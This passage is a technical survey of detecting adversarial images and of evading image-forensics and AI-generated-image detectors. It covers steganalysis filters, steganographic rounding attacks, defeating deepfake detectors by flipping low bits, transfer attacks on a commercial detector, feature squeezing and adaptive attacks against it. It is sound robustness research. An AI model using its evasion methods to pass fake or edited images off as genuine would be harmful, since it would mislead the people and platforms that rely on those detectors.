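After every update, training sets the filter's centre weight back to −1 and divides the other weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This division can make training unstable. *Noise and Edge Based Dual Branch Image Manipulation Detection* gives the example of a filter whose other weights add up to −0.01. Dividing by −0.01 multiplies each of them by −100, so a weight of 0.02 becomes −2, and the later layers suddenly receive very different input.

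Learned filters may still be worth using. *MVSS-Net* (2021), a network for finding edited regions, uses the constrained layer instead of SRM filters because it gave better results. *Constrained R-CNN* (2019) reports that objects remain clearly recognisable in the layer's output, more so than with SRM filters. The constraint therefore only partly suppresses the picture, which may help in finding an edited object but is less obviously useful for finding noise.

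### Steganalysis applied to adversarial examples

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) tried one of the simplest steganalysis methods on MNIST. They predicted each pixel with the second filter above (1/2 for direct neighbours, −1/4 for diagonal ones) and scored each image by averaging the differences between actual and predicted values, giving less weight to areas where pixels vary a lot. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and no clean test image exceeded it.

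PGD attacks on two classifiers used L∞ budgets (ε) from 0.01 to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. For an ordinary classifier, the detection rate was 0% at ε = 0.05, 53% at 0.10, 98% at 0.15 and 100% from 0.20 upwards. For an adversarially trained classifier, it was 5% at 0.30, 57% at 0.37 and 99.9% at 0.50.

Adversarial training copes with small perturbations and the filter catches large ones, so the two defences complement each other. When Schöttle and colleagues combined them, the system handled at least 96% of attacked images correctly at every budget, so the joint success rate was at most about 4%. With the filter and the ordinary classifier, that rate could be as high as about 50%.

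The attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not try to evade the filter, and MNIST's plain background makes noise unusually easy to find. The low detection rates for the adversarially trained classifier also point to a weakness in the method, because attacks on this classifier changed the pixels more uniformly. If an attack raises all nine pixels of a patch from 100 to 102, the predicted value of the centre pixel rises with its actual value, and the residual stays at 0.

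Liu and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 classifier on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and trained separate detectors for FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and the C&W attack. Some detectors used the SRM, and others used SPAM, an older and smaller feature set that records sequences of differences between adjacent pixels. In a row of four pixels with the value 100, the three differences are 0, 0 and 0. If an attack raises the third pixel to 102, they become 0, −2 and 2, a sequence that is rarer in smooth areas. SPAM limits each difference to the range from −3 to 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible sequences. It counts them separately for straight and diagonal directions, so it has 686 features.

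Liu and colleagues also estimated where an attacker would be likely to change each image. For C&W, they attacked the image themselves, aiming at 100 randomly chosen classes, and averaged the size of the change at each pixel. The detector then gave more weight to the pixels that changed most. This clearly helped against C&W, which was the hardest of the four attacks to detect:

| Features | Detection rate, C&W | False-positive rate |
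|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 68% | 30% |
| SPAM, weighted | 83% | 20% |
| SRM | 91% | 12% |
| SRM, weighted | 93% | 8% |

The weighted SRM detected 98% of adversarial images made using FGSM with ε = 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and wrongly rejected 2% of clean ones. These are good results for such small perturbations, but each detector was tested only on the attack it was trained on, and the attacker did not know about the detector.

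The method does less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. Size seems to matter because SPAM counts how often each of 343 possible sequences of three pixel differences occurs, and a small image has few sequences to count. An MNIST digit has only 28 × 25 = 700 horizontal sequences, while a 224×224 photograph has about 49,500 in each colour channel.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't directly repeat the attack on their detector, because it isn't a neural network, but this is weak protection. Gragnaniello and colleagues cite earlier attacks on SPAM-based detectors that worked well, though slowly. Orthogonal-gradient attacks, which keep the steps against the classifier and the detector from interfering with each other, have since defeated several published detectors, including one based on steganalysis.

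### Steganography on the attacker's side

Steganography is designed to change images without leaving a statistical trace, so it should help attackers evade detectors based on steganalysis. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) tested steganography for attack and steganalysis for defence on 18,000 ImageNet images, with EfficientNet-b0, a newer CNN, as the classifier.

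For the defence, Bonnet and colleagues used SRNet, a deep CNN for steganalysis that avoids pooling to preserve fine noise. They trained it only on FGSM images, but it generalised well. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected 93% to 95% of images from each of four attacks, including PGD and C&W. The SRM detected only 65% to 80%. Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the higher figures that Liu and colleagues had reported, perhaps because their own attacks were subtler or because they had rounded the images to whole pixel values.

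PGD fooled the classifier on 88.0% of images, and SRNet missed 6.7% of those images, so the attack got past both networks on 5.9% of images. SRNet stopped about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Bonnet and colleagues then changed how the attacker rounds the image. An attack usually produces fractional pixel values, and a digital image needs whole ones, so the attacker can choose which way to round each value. They gave every possible change a cost that reflects how easily a steganalyst would notice it:

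cost of changing pixel i by ℓ levels = ℓ² / σᵢ²

Here σᵢ² is the estimated variance of the noise around pixel i. Changing a pixel by one level carries a penalty of 1 in a smooth sky with a variance of 1, but only 0.01 in grass with a variance of 100. The attacker looks for the set of whole-number changes that fools the classifier with the lowest total penalty.

A refinement called GINA processes the image in 12 interleaved groups of pixels, and divides the penalty for a change by 9 if it has the same sign as the changes already made nearby. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to change in the same direction, which probably hides the changes from residual filters, as with the uniformly raised patch above.

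| Rounding method | Classifier fooled | SRNet detection rate | Joint success rate | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.9% | 84 |
| Variance-based costs, 4 values per pixel | 88.2% | 82.6% | 15.3% | 114 |
| GINA, 2 values per pixel | 88.0% | 44.2% | 49.1% | 168 |
| GINA, 4 values per pixel | 88.2% | 20.7% | 69.9% | 232 |

A colour version of the SRM did even worse, with its detection rate falling from 81% to 4%. The strongest attack needed almost three times the distortion, but Bonnet and colleagues judged it imperceptible. Its L2 change of 232, spread over 150,528 pixel values, typically alters each value by about 0.6 brightness levels out of 255.

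The attacker in this test did not use SRNet's gradients or parameters and needed to know only that a detector might look for unusual noise. Bonnet and colleagues concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender, but they left open whether training SRNet on images made this way would restore its accuracy.

### Adding the classifier's uncertainty

Pixel noise is a poor clue when an attack hardly changes the pixels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* that such attacks show up instead in the classifier's low confidence, because an attack that makes the smallest possible change usually stops just past the class boundary. An attack such as PGD goes well past the boundary and makes the classifier confident, but leaves more noise in the image.

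Their detector therefore has two streams, each a CNN with the same design. One receives the image. The other receives a gradient, computed in three steps:

1. Run the classifier and take the class it predicts.
2. Compute the loss as if that prediction were correct, which is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave it.
3. Backpropagate this loss to the pixels and take the absolute values.

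If the classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01, and if it gives 0.51, the loss is 0.67. The gradient therefore tends to be larger when the probability is lower. The detector adds the scores of the two streams.

The design borrows from steganalysis. The early layers have no average pooling, and shortcut connections carry the weak signal past layers that might degrade it. On ImageNet, when the attacker didn't know about the detector, it was 91% accurate against DDN, an attack that makes very small changes, compared with 66% for the SRM. Against C&W it was 96% accurate, compared with 87%. Both were more than 99% accurate against PGD.

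Removing parts of the detector confirmed that the streams help mainly against different attacks. Without the image stream, accuracy against C&W fell from 96% to 68%, but accuracy against DDN barely changed. Without the gradient stream, accuracy fell from 91% to 76% against DDN but by only 4 points against C&W. Removing the shortcuts lowered accuracy against C&W to 66%, about the same drop as removing the whole image stream.

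Chen and colleagues also tested a fully informed attacker, who added the detector's loss to the C&W objective. The success rate was 7.0%, compared with 77.8% for C&W against the classifier alone. This result is less impressive than it looks because the attack may have been weak. C&W has no fixed perturbation budget and should fool an undefended network on nearly every image, so 77.8% is already low. The adapted attack also added the perturbation size and the two losses together, apparently without searching for the best way to weight them. Its images were only 11% further from the originals than before, so the attacker probably had room for more distortion.

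### Networks that detect edited photographs

Some CNNs only detect edited images and do not protect a separate classifier. Evading them is simpler in principle, because the attacker has to fool one network instead of two. For these networks, the detection rate is the share of edited images that they flag.

Gragnaniello and colleagues tested three such CNNs: Bayar and Stamm's; a small network that reproduces some of the rich-model features; and Xception, a much deeper general-purpose CNN. They also tested a conventional detector, an SVM that uses similar hand-designed features. They took small patches of images from nine cameras and blurred, resized, compressed or median-filtered them. (A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.) Without an attack, most detection rates were above 98%.

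They then applied FGSM with ε = 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the smallest change that survives rounding. The detection rate of Bayar and Stamm's network fell to practically 0% for all eight kinds and strengths of editing. Xception's rate fell to 18% or less. The small rich-model network's rate fell to between 0% and 32% in seven cases, but it still detected 88% of images edited with a 7×7 median filter.

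The attacks worked against other detectors in some cases but not others. Noise made for Bayar and Stamm's network cut the SVM's detection of strongly compressed images from 100% to 0.06%, but left its detection of 7×7 median filtering at 99%. The drop to 0.06% is further evidence against relying on a detector that isn't a neural network, because the attacker didn't need a gradient from the SVM.

Gragnaniello and colleagues explain the unevenness by distinguishing two ways to evade a detector. An attacker can exploit one detector's weaknesses by pushing the image just across its boundary, as FGSM does, or restore the statistics of an unedited photograph, which should fool any detector. To restore the statistics, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network repairs median-filtered images and a second tries to tell the repaired images from real ones. When they used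 a deeper second network, none of the four detectors flagged more than half of the repaired images.

An attacker may not need any of this, because printing and scanning an edited image may be enough to evade detection. In *Printing and Scanning Attack for Image Counter Forensics*, James, Gupta and Raviv (2020) printed edited photographs and scanned the prints. They tested three CNNs, including Bayar and Stamm's and a new one that combines the constrained layer with a deep network. The CNNs classified each image as blurred, median-filtered, noisy or unedited. Accuracy was above 99% on the files before printing and between 22% and 26% on the scans, where guessing would give 25%.

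These figures count every wrong answer, including a blurred photograph labelled as median-filtered, which a user would still treat as edited. So they don't measure the share of edited images that would pass as genuine.

Training on scans from one printer raised accuracy on that printer to between 67% and 75%. But the same networks reached only 30% to 48% on a printer of another make, and 47% to 61% on a different model of the same make. Each printer seems to leave its own pattern, since the networks learned to tell the three printers apart with 90% to 96% accuracy.

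### Networks that detect AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images also depend on traces that people can't see, and attackers can remove or mask them. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, studied a detector based on ResNet-50 and trained on 720,000 images. It still worked on JPEG-compressed and blurred images, and on images from generators not used in its training. Its AUC on the test images was about 0.97.

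A fully informed attacker who could flip the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level out of 255, cut the detector's AUC to 0.0005. With an AUC that low, almost every attacked fake scores as more authentic than almost every real photograph. Flipping the lowest bit of 1% of pixels let half of the fakes pass as real. Making real photographs look fake took flips in about 7% of pixels.

Carlini and Farid also tried a partly informed attack, using a substitute detector that was smaller and less accurate, with an AUC of 0.85. Images that fooled the substitute still cut the original detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22.

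The detector was far more fragile than an ordinary classifier. An L2 change of only 0.02 reduced its detection rate to 50%, while an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture needed a change more than 16 times as large. The average perturbation followed the 8×8 grid that JPEG compression uses, so Carlini and Farid suspected that the detector had partly learned a JPEG artefact in its training data. Relying on very faint traces may make a network both accurate and easy to fool, since equally faint changes can erase or imitate those traces.

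An attacker often doesn't need to get one particular image past a detector. If a website's detector catches 90% of fake profile pictures, someone who keeps uploading different ones will need ten attempts on average to get one through.

More recent detectors can still be evaded. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested two CNNs and two detectors built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. The attacker had no access to the target detector and optimised against the other three, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The most effective attack, Diverse Input, randomly transforms the image at each step, for example by resizing it, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. It cut the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.02 or less. The attack altered real photographs to look fake and fakes to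 look real, which lowers the AUC more than altering only the fakes.

Mavali and colleagues then tested HIVE, a commercial service, with images optimised against all four detectors. At a false-positive rate of 5%, HIVE's detection rate fell from 99% to 30%, and the company confirmed the weakness. The test used only 200 images because the website limits use.

Replacing the CLIP features in one detector with an adversarially trained version raised its AUC under the Diverse Input attack from practically 0 to at least 0.72, but lowered its AUC on clean images from 0.914 to 0.844. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector still caught only about 30% of the attacked fakes.

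*RAID* (2025) provides a set of ready-made adversarial images that transfer well between detectors, which makes testing a new detector quicker. A detector that fails on them isn't robust, but passing is weaker evidence because nobody optimised the images against that detector. Mavali and colleagues also object that the perturbations are large enough to spoil the images, and that the benchmark leaves out the processing that images go through online.

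### What recompression does to attacker and detector

Social media platforms usually shrink and recompress images. JPEG compression splits an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, converts each block into a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. If the rounding step for a fine pattern is 10, a strength of 3 becomes 0. This rounding can remove adversarial noise, which often consists of fine patterns, but it can also remove much of the evidence that a forensic detector needs.

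Carlini and Farid found that their smallest perturbations disappeared even when they saved the image as a PNG, a lossless format, because saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number. To avoid this, they built the version that flips the lowest bits, and it could also survive JPEG compression.

Mavali and colleagues measured the effect on both sides. Medium processing, which resembles a typical platform's, shrank images to 75% of their size and compressed them at JPEG quality 50. Heavy processing added blur and noise, halved the size and used JPEG quality 20. The table gives the average AUC of the four detectors, with ranges for Diverse Input because the paper's main results and appendix differ.

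| | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD, optimised on one other detector | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Diverse Input | 0.00–0.02 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.28–0.44 |

Processing weakened the attacks, but it also worsened the detectors' performance on unattacked images. After medium processing, the Diverse Input attack still left the detectors far worse than chance. Heavy processing alone harmed the two CNNs most, reducing their AUCs from about 0.85 to 0.47 and 0.56. The performance of one of the CLIP-based detectors barely changed, probably because it relies less on fine detail. Recompression would probably also harm a residual-based detector of evasion attacks, since it would erode the noise that the detector measures.

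*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested detectors that rebuild an image with a generative model and measure how closely the copy matches the original. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) slightly improved their performance under attack, but heavier compression cancelled the benefit. Blurring had a similar effect.

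An attacker can also plan for resizing, compression and screenshots. The attack in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) accounted for all three while optimising each image, and confined its changes to bands like those that hold the text in a meme. Detectors with an AUC of about 0.99 on clean images did much worse on the attacked images, and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

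Defenders can also prepare for ordinary processing. Bayar and Stamm found in *On the robustness of constrained convolutional neural networks to JPEG post-compression* that their constrained CNN could still detect resizing in recompressed images where earlier methods failed. The detector in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) kept its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on real and generated images) above 80% under compression, resizing and blurring. Neither result involved an attacker, and Carlini and Farid defeated a detector that had also withstood compression and blurring.

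Recompressing an image can even help detect edits. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) compresses an image at several quality levels, such as 50, 75 and 90, and examines what changes each time. In one of its examples, the edited region responds inconsistently across the levels, which reveals the edit.

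## Can a CNN's reaction to altered copies of an input reveal tampering?

A detector can make a slightly altered copy of each input, run the classifier on both versions and compare the outputs. Rounding the colours or smoothing the image a little rarely changes how a CNN classifies a clean photograph but often changes how it classifies an adversarial example.

A CNN's reaction to altered copies can reveal tampering partly because many attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes. Suppose a clean photograph has logits of 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and rounding the colours shifts the gap between them by 1. The answer is still "cat". If an attack has brought "dog" to 5.2 and "cat" to 5.0, the same shift can turn the answer back to "cat".

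The other reason is that the alteration can erase the perturbation itself, which may restore the right answer even when the classifier was confident of the wrong one. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tuned their attacks to produce confident errors. On CIFAR-10 images altered by the L2 version of the C&W attack, the classifier gave the wrong class an average probability above 97%. Reducing the colours to 4 bits still restored the correct label for 84% of these images.

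### Feature squeezing

To squeeze an image, in Xu and colleagues' sense, is to remove detail that the classifier doesn't need. One of their squeezers reduces the colour depth. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, it computes

squeezed v = round( v · (2ⁱ − 1) ) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With 3 bits, a value of 0.40 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. If an attack raises it to 0.43, it still becomes 3/7, so the change disappears. But 0.49 and 0.52 become 0.43 and 0.57, so rounding enlarges a change of 0.03 to 0.14. The rounded values are 1/7 apart, so a change of 0.03 disappears about four times out of five.

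The second squeezer is a median filter, which removes isolated changes to a few pixels, even when the changes are large. The third, non-local means, finds similar patches across a wide area of the image and averages them, which tends to cancel out their noise.

The detector compares the classifier's probabilities g before and after squeezing, using the L1 distance:

score = Σᵢ | g(x)ᵢ − g(x_squeezed)ᵢ |

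The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the classifier moves from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another. In an example with three classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, original | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| Clean cat, squeezed | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
| Attacked cat, original | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | |
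| Attacked cat, squeezed | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.82 + 0.84 + 0.02 = 1.68 |

With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean training images exceed it. This requires no adversarial examples, unlike training a detector on them. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-10. A score of 1.14 means that squeezing moved 57% of the probability to other classes, so the CNN's predictions also change greatly for some clean colour photographs.

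The tests used up to eleven attacks per dataset, with 100 images for each attack. The attacker did not know about the detector.

| Dataset | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of C&W images, 77% of DeepFool images, 55% of images from the basic iterative method (BIM) and 21% of FGSM images. Six of the eleven attacks were versions of C&W, which raised the average. Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers are best at undoing small perturbations, and that FGSM and BIM make larger ones than C&W. On CIFAR-10, this can explain the FGSM result but not the BIM result, because BIM changed the images slightly less than the L∞ versions of C&W did.

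Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where 1-bit colour alone detected 90% of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter alone detected 83.6%, and adding the other two squeezers raised that by less than one percentage point.

### A network that reads the difference

The L1 score doesn't record which classes gained probability and which lost it. Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019), in *Hawkeye*, keep this information by giving a second network the whole vector of differences between logits:

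Z(x) = G(x) − G(x_q)

Here G gives the classifier's logits, and x_q is a copy of the image quantised by rounding each pixel value down to a multiple of a step size s. With s = 64, values of 70 and 78 both become 64. The second network has four fully connected layers, and the system rejects the image if that network's output exceeds 0.5. Hawkeye needs adversarial examples for training, which Koo and colleagues made with FGSM at varying strengths.

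The step has to be larger than the perturbation, but not too much larger. On MNIST, with the perturbation size ε measured in brightness levels out of 255, a detector with a step of s = 16 caught 98% of FGSM images at ε = 4 but only 7% at ε = 16. With s = 64, it caught all of them at ε = 16 but only 17% at ε = 2. On ImageNet, with s = 64, the detection rate was 72% at ε = 2 and 99% at ε = 8, but the false-positive rate was about 18%.

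To reduce false alarms, Koo and colleagues combined detectors with s = 64 and s = 128 and rejected an image only if both flagged it. The false-positive rate fell from 3.8% to 0.2% on MNIST, as expected if the two detectors made mistakes independently (3.8% × 5.1% ≈ 0.2%). On ImageNet it fell from 18.2% to 8.8%, but independent mistakes would have given about 3.5%, so the detectors evidently tend to reject the same clean photographs.

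The combination also misses more weak attacks. On ImageNet at ε = 2, more than 85% of attacks fooled the undefended classifier, and about 40% still got past both the classifier and the detectors.

Hawkeye's AUC on ImageNet was 0.97, compared with 0.43 for feature squeezing in the same test. The comparison favours Hawkeye because it was trained on FGSM, the attack that feature squeezing handles worst. The tests covered only FGSM and its iterative version. Koo and colleagues also tried attacks made on a substitute classifier, which lowered detection on ImageNet at ε = 8 only from 98.7% to 96.1%. But that attacker knows less about the classifier and still ignores the detector, so the result doesn't show how well Hawkeye would detect an adaptive attack.

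Hawkeye also flagged 82% of the ImageNet photographs that Koo and colleagues darkened and 78% of those to which they added simulated lens dirt. They count this as a strength because such images can also mislead a classifier. But these flags would be false alarms for an operator who treats every rejection as an attack.

### Shuffling the image

The detector in *ShuffleDetect* alters the image more drastically. It cuts the image into 16 square patches, rearranges them at random up to 100 times, and rejects the image if the CNN's answer changes in more than a set share of the rearrangements. The answer can stay the same for a clean image, presumably because CNNs rely heavily on local textures, which stay intact within each patch, while a perturbation may work only when its parts are in the right places.

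The tests used ten CNNs, 100 clean ImageNet photographs and eight attacks, all designed to fool only the CNNs. Some attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce a particular wrong class, while for others any wrong class counted as success.

| Share of rearrangements needed to reject | Detection rate, targeted | Detection rate, untargeted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 51% | 100% | 88% | about 33% |
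| More than 91% | 99% | 66% | about 15% |

Targeted attacks may be easier to detect because making a CNN assign an image to a particular class takes a more complex pattern, which shuffling can break. Even the stricter setting rejects about one clean photograph in seven, which is too many for most uses.

At the 51% setting, *ShuffleDetect* and feature squeezing each did better against a different attack. Against an untargeted evolutionary algorithm, which searches without gradients, *ShuffleDetect* detected 95% of images and feature squeezing 41%. Against the untargeted L2 version of PGD, *ShuffleDetect* detected 79% and feature squeezing 94%.

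### Covering part of the image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and run the classifier at each position. They measure the classifier's uncertainty by its entropy and average this over all n positions:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ( − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log₂ pᵢⱼ )

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j when the square is at position i. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.08. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97. The default threshold is 0.1, so a clean image passes only if the classifier remains about 99% sure at a typical position.

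This score measures how uncertain the prediction is at each position, but not whether predictions differ between positions. If covering one corner changed a confident "dog" to an equally confident "cat", the entropy would stay near zero. Feature squeezing would give the same change a score close to 2.

Li and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They don't report false-positive rates, but these can be calculated from the published precision and recall if the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as the accuracy figures imply. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate for five of the attacks on a ResNet-18.

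| Attack | 3×3 mask, 96% accurate classifier | 7×7 mask, 96% accurate classifier | 9×9 mask, 96% accurate classifier | 7×7 mask, 81% accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% / 4% | 97% / 5% | 99% / 13% | 88% / 32% |
| DeepFool | 89% / 6% | 95% / 15% | 96% / 20% | 89% / 42% |
| FGSM | 98% / 30% | 93% / 22% | 91% / 24% | 84% / 54% |
| PGD | 70% / 28% | 75% / 23% | 82% / 33% | 81% / 57% |
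| BIM | 56% / 35% | 81% / 56% | 62% / 41% | 13% / 9% |

Mask size matters little on average. Over all ten attacks, the detector's mean accuracy was 79% with the 3×3 mask, 81% with the 7×7 and 79% with the 9×9. The classifier's accuracy matters much more. With the weaker ResNet-18, the mean fell from 81% to 65% (guessing would give 50%). A weak classifier's predictions on clean images are often uncertain, so their entropy overlaps with that of predictions on attacked images.

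Even these figures are optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and kept the best. A defender must choose one threshold without knowing which attack to expect. They also compare their detector's 76% accuracy against PGD with about 47% for adversarial training, but the two numbers measure different things. The 76% is the share of correct decisions about whether an image is clean, where random guessing would score 50%. The 47% is the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly out of ten classes. Li and colleagues did not test the detector against an adaptive attacker.

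### Comparing the CNN with simpler models

A defender can also leave the image alone and run a different model on it. Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, trained simple models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, to imitate a CNN's predictions. These surrogates should agree with the CNN on clean images, but a perturbation designed for the CNN may affect them differently. Feldsar and colleagues tried three tests:

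- **Prediction deviation** rejects an image if the surrogate and the CNN choose different classes. It has no threshold, so its false-positive rate depends on how well the surrogate imitates the CNN.
- **Distance deviation** rejects it if the L1 distance between their probabilities is too large.
- **Confidence drop** rejects it if the surrogate is too unsure of its own answer.

They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), with 23 attack settings, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%. Distance deviation detected 92%, 88% and 98% of successful adversarial examples on the three datasets, with false-positive rates of 4.8% to 5.9%. On CIFAR-10, it did best where feature squeezing did worst:

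| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Distance deviation | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 69% | 96% |
| DeepFool | 68% | 94% |
| FGSM, three budgets | 99.8–100% | 0–3% |
| BIM, three budgets | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, three budgets | 100% | 0% |

Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce Xu and colleagues' better results for feature squeezing, and suggest that the two groups generated their attacks differently. The perturbation budgets probably matter too. Feldsar and colleagues used L∞ budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, while Xu and colleagues' BIM images differed from the originals by only 0.008. A change of 0.3 to a colour photograph is plainly visible, so the zeros don't show that feature squeezing would miss subtle attacks.

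Combining prediction deviation with confidence drop raised detection on CIFAR-10 to 98%, with 4.7% false positives. But Feldsar and colleagues had selected the surrogates using examples of the same attacks. When they used only one attack for selection, performance on CIFAR-10 varied considerably, as it did for the competing detectors.

They also tested a partly informed attacker, who knew the CNN completely but had to train substitutes for the surrogates. Detection stayed about as high as against ordinary attacks. This is stronger evidence than there is for Hawkeye or the sliding mask, but the test leaves out an attacker who has the trained surrogates. Such an attacker could follow gradients through a logistic regression as easily as through the CNN.

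### Adversarial examples that survive the changes

All these detectors rely on adversarial examples being unstable, but an attacker can make stable ones. BIM and PGD do so even without knowledge of the detector, because they push the image well past the decision boundary. This may explain why BIM was the hardest attack for the sliding mask to detect, and why feature squeezing missed every large BIM and PGD perturbation in Feldsar and colleagues' test.

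He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tried to build adversarial images that would still fool the classifier after feature squeezing. They first attacked each squeezer separately. For smoothing, they put a median filter in front of the classifier and optimised through both. Colour reduction is harder to attack because rounding has no useful gradient, since its output changes only when a pixel crosses a rounding boundary. The team therefore optimised against the ordinary classifier, checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled it, and restarted many times from random perturbations.

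| Squeezer | Dataset | Attack success rate | Average L2 change | L2 change without squeezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 1 bit | MNIST | 100% | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| Colour, 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Median, 3×3 | MNIST | 100% | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Median, 2×2 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Colour reduction forced the attacker to make larger changes, though He and colleagues judged those on CIFAR-10 imperceptible. Smoothing cost the attacker nothing.

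To defeat the full detector, the attack must also keep the L1 score low, so He and colleagues added this score to the quantity the attack minimises. In the earlier example, the attacker would look for an image with probabilities of 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01 before squeezing and 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02 after, which gives a score of 0.06, the same as the clean cat's. The attack succeeded on 100% of MNIST images, with similar results on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues concluded that the combined detector was little stronger than colour reduction alone.

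Xu and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper, where they ran the attack on their own MNIST classifier with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The joint success rate was 68% for untargeted attacks, and 44% and 24% for two kinds of targeted attack. They objected that many of the images had changed too much to count. When they clipped the perturbations to an L∞ limit of 0.3, the rate fell to 1% for untargeted attacks and 0% for targeted ones.

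The clipping test is weak evidence for the detector because clipping a finished perturbation is likely to make it fail, whereas a capable attacker would optimise within the limit from the start, as PGD does. The limit is also stricter than the one Xu and colleagues applied to attackers who ignored the detector. One of the C&W attacks in their main MNIST test had an average L∞ change of 0.66 and an average L2 change of 2.87. The untargeted adaptive images had a larger L∞ change, 0.79, but about the same L2 change, 2.80.

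Their more promising countermeasure was to randomly vary the 1-bit squeezer's cutoff between black and white, which reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised it back to about 47%, but needed more distortion, with an average L2 change of 3.63.

Xu and colleagues tested their reply only on MNIST, which suits colour reduction unusually well because an attacker has to change a black pixel by half the brightness range to turn it white. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of their detector's success comes from the median filter, the squeezer that He and colleagues had overcome without extra distortion.

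## How far do detectors cut evasion when the attacker does not react to them?

When the attacker ignores the detector, the joint success rate in published tests ranges from about 5% to almost 100%. Many papers don't report this rate. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier work often leaves out how the classifier and detector perform together.

A detection rate alone still sets an upper limit on the evasion rate. If a detector rejects 94% of attacked images, at most 6% can both pass it and fool the classifier. The evasion rate is lower if some of the images that pass don't fool the classifier.

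### Reported reductions

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, measured attack success with and without a detector. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, published attack success and detection separately, and multiplying the two gives the joint success rate. *VoteAlign* (2026) and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) report detection rates, which give only an upper limit on the joint rate. The table also includes three older results from Bonnet, Koo and Xu and their colleagues. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published ones, and a dash marks a missing figure.

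| Detector and source | Data | Attack | Success before | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Joint success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, in *VoteAlign* | ImageNet | PGD, ε = 3/255 | – | 38% | 0.08% | at most 62%* |
| Second network, Bechtle and colleagues | Simulated particle collisions | CONSERVAttack | 89% | 91–94%* | – | about 5–8% |
| A²D, in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* | CIFAR-10 | Average of four | – | 94% | 13%* | at most 6%* |
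| Mahalanobis distance, Lorenz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 99.9% | 52%* | 5% | 48%* |
| Nearest neighbours, Lorenz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 100% | 61%* | 5% | 39%* |
| Highest softmax probability, Lorenz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 99.9% | 0.7%* | 5% | 99%* |
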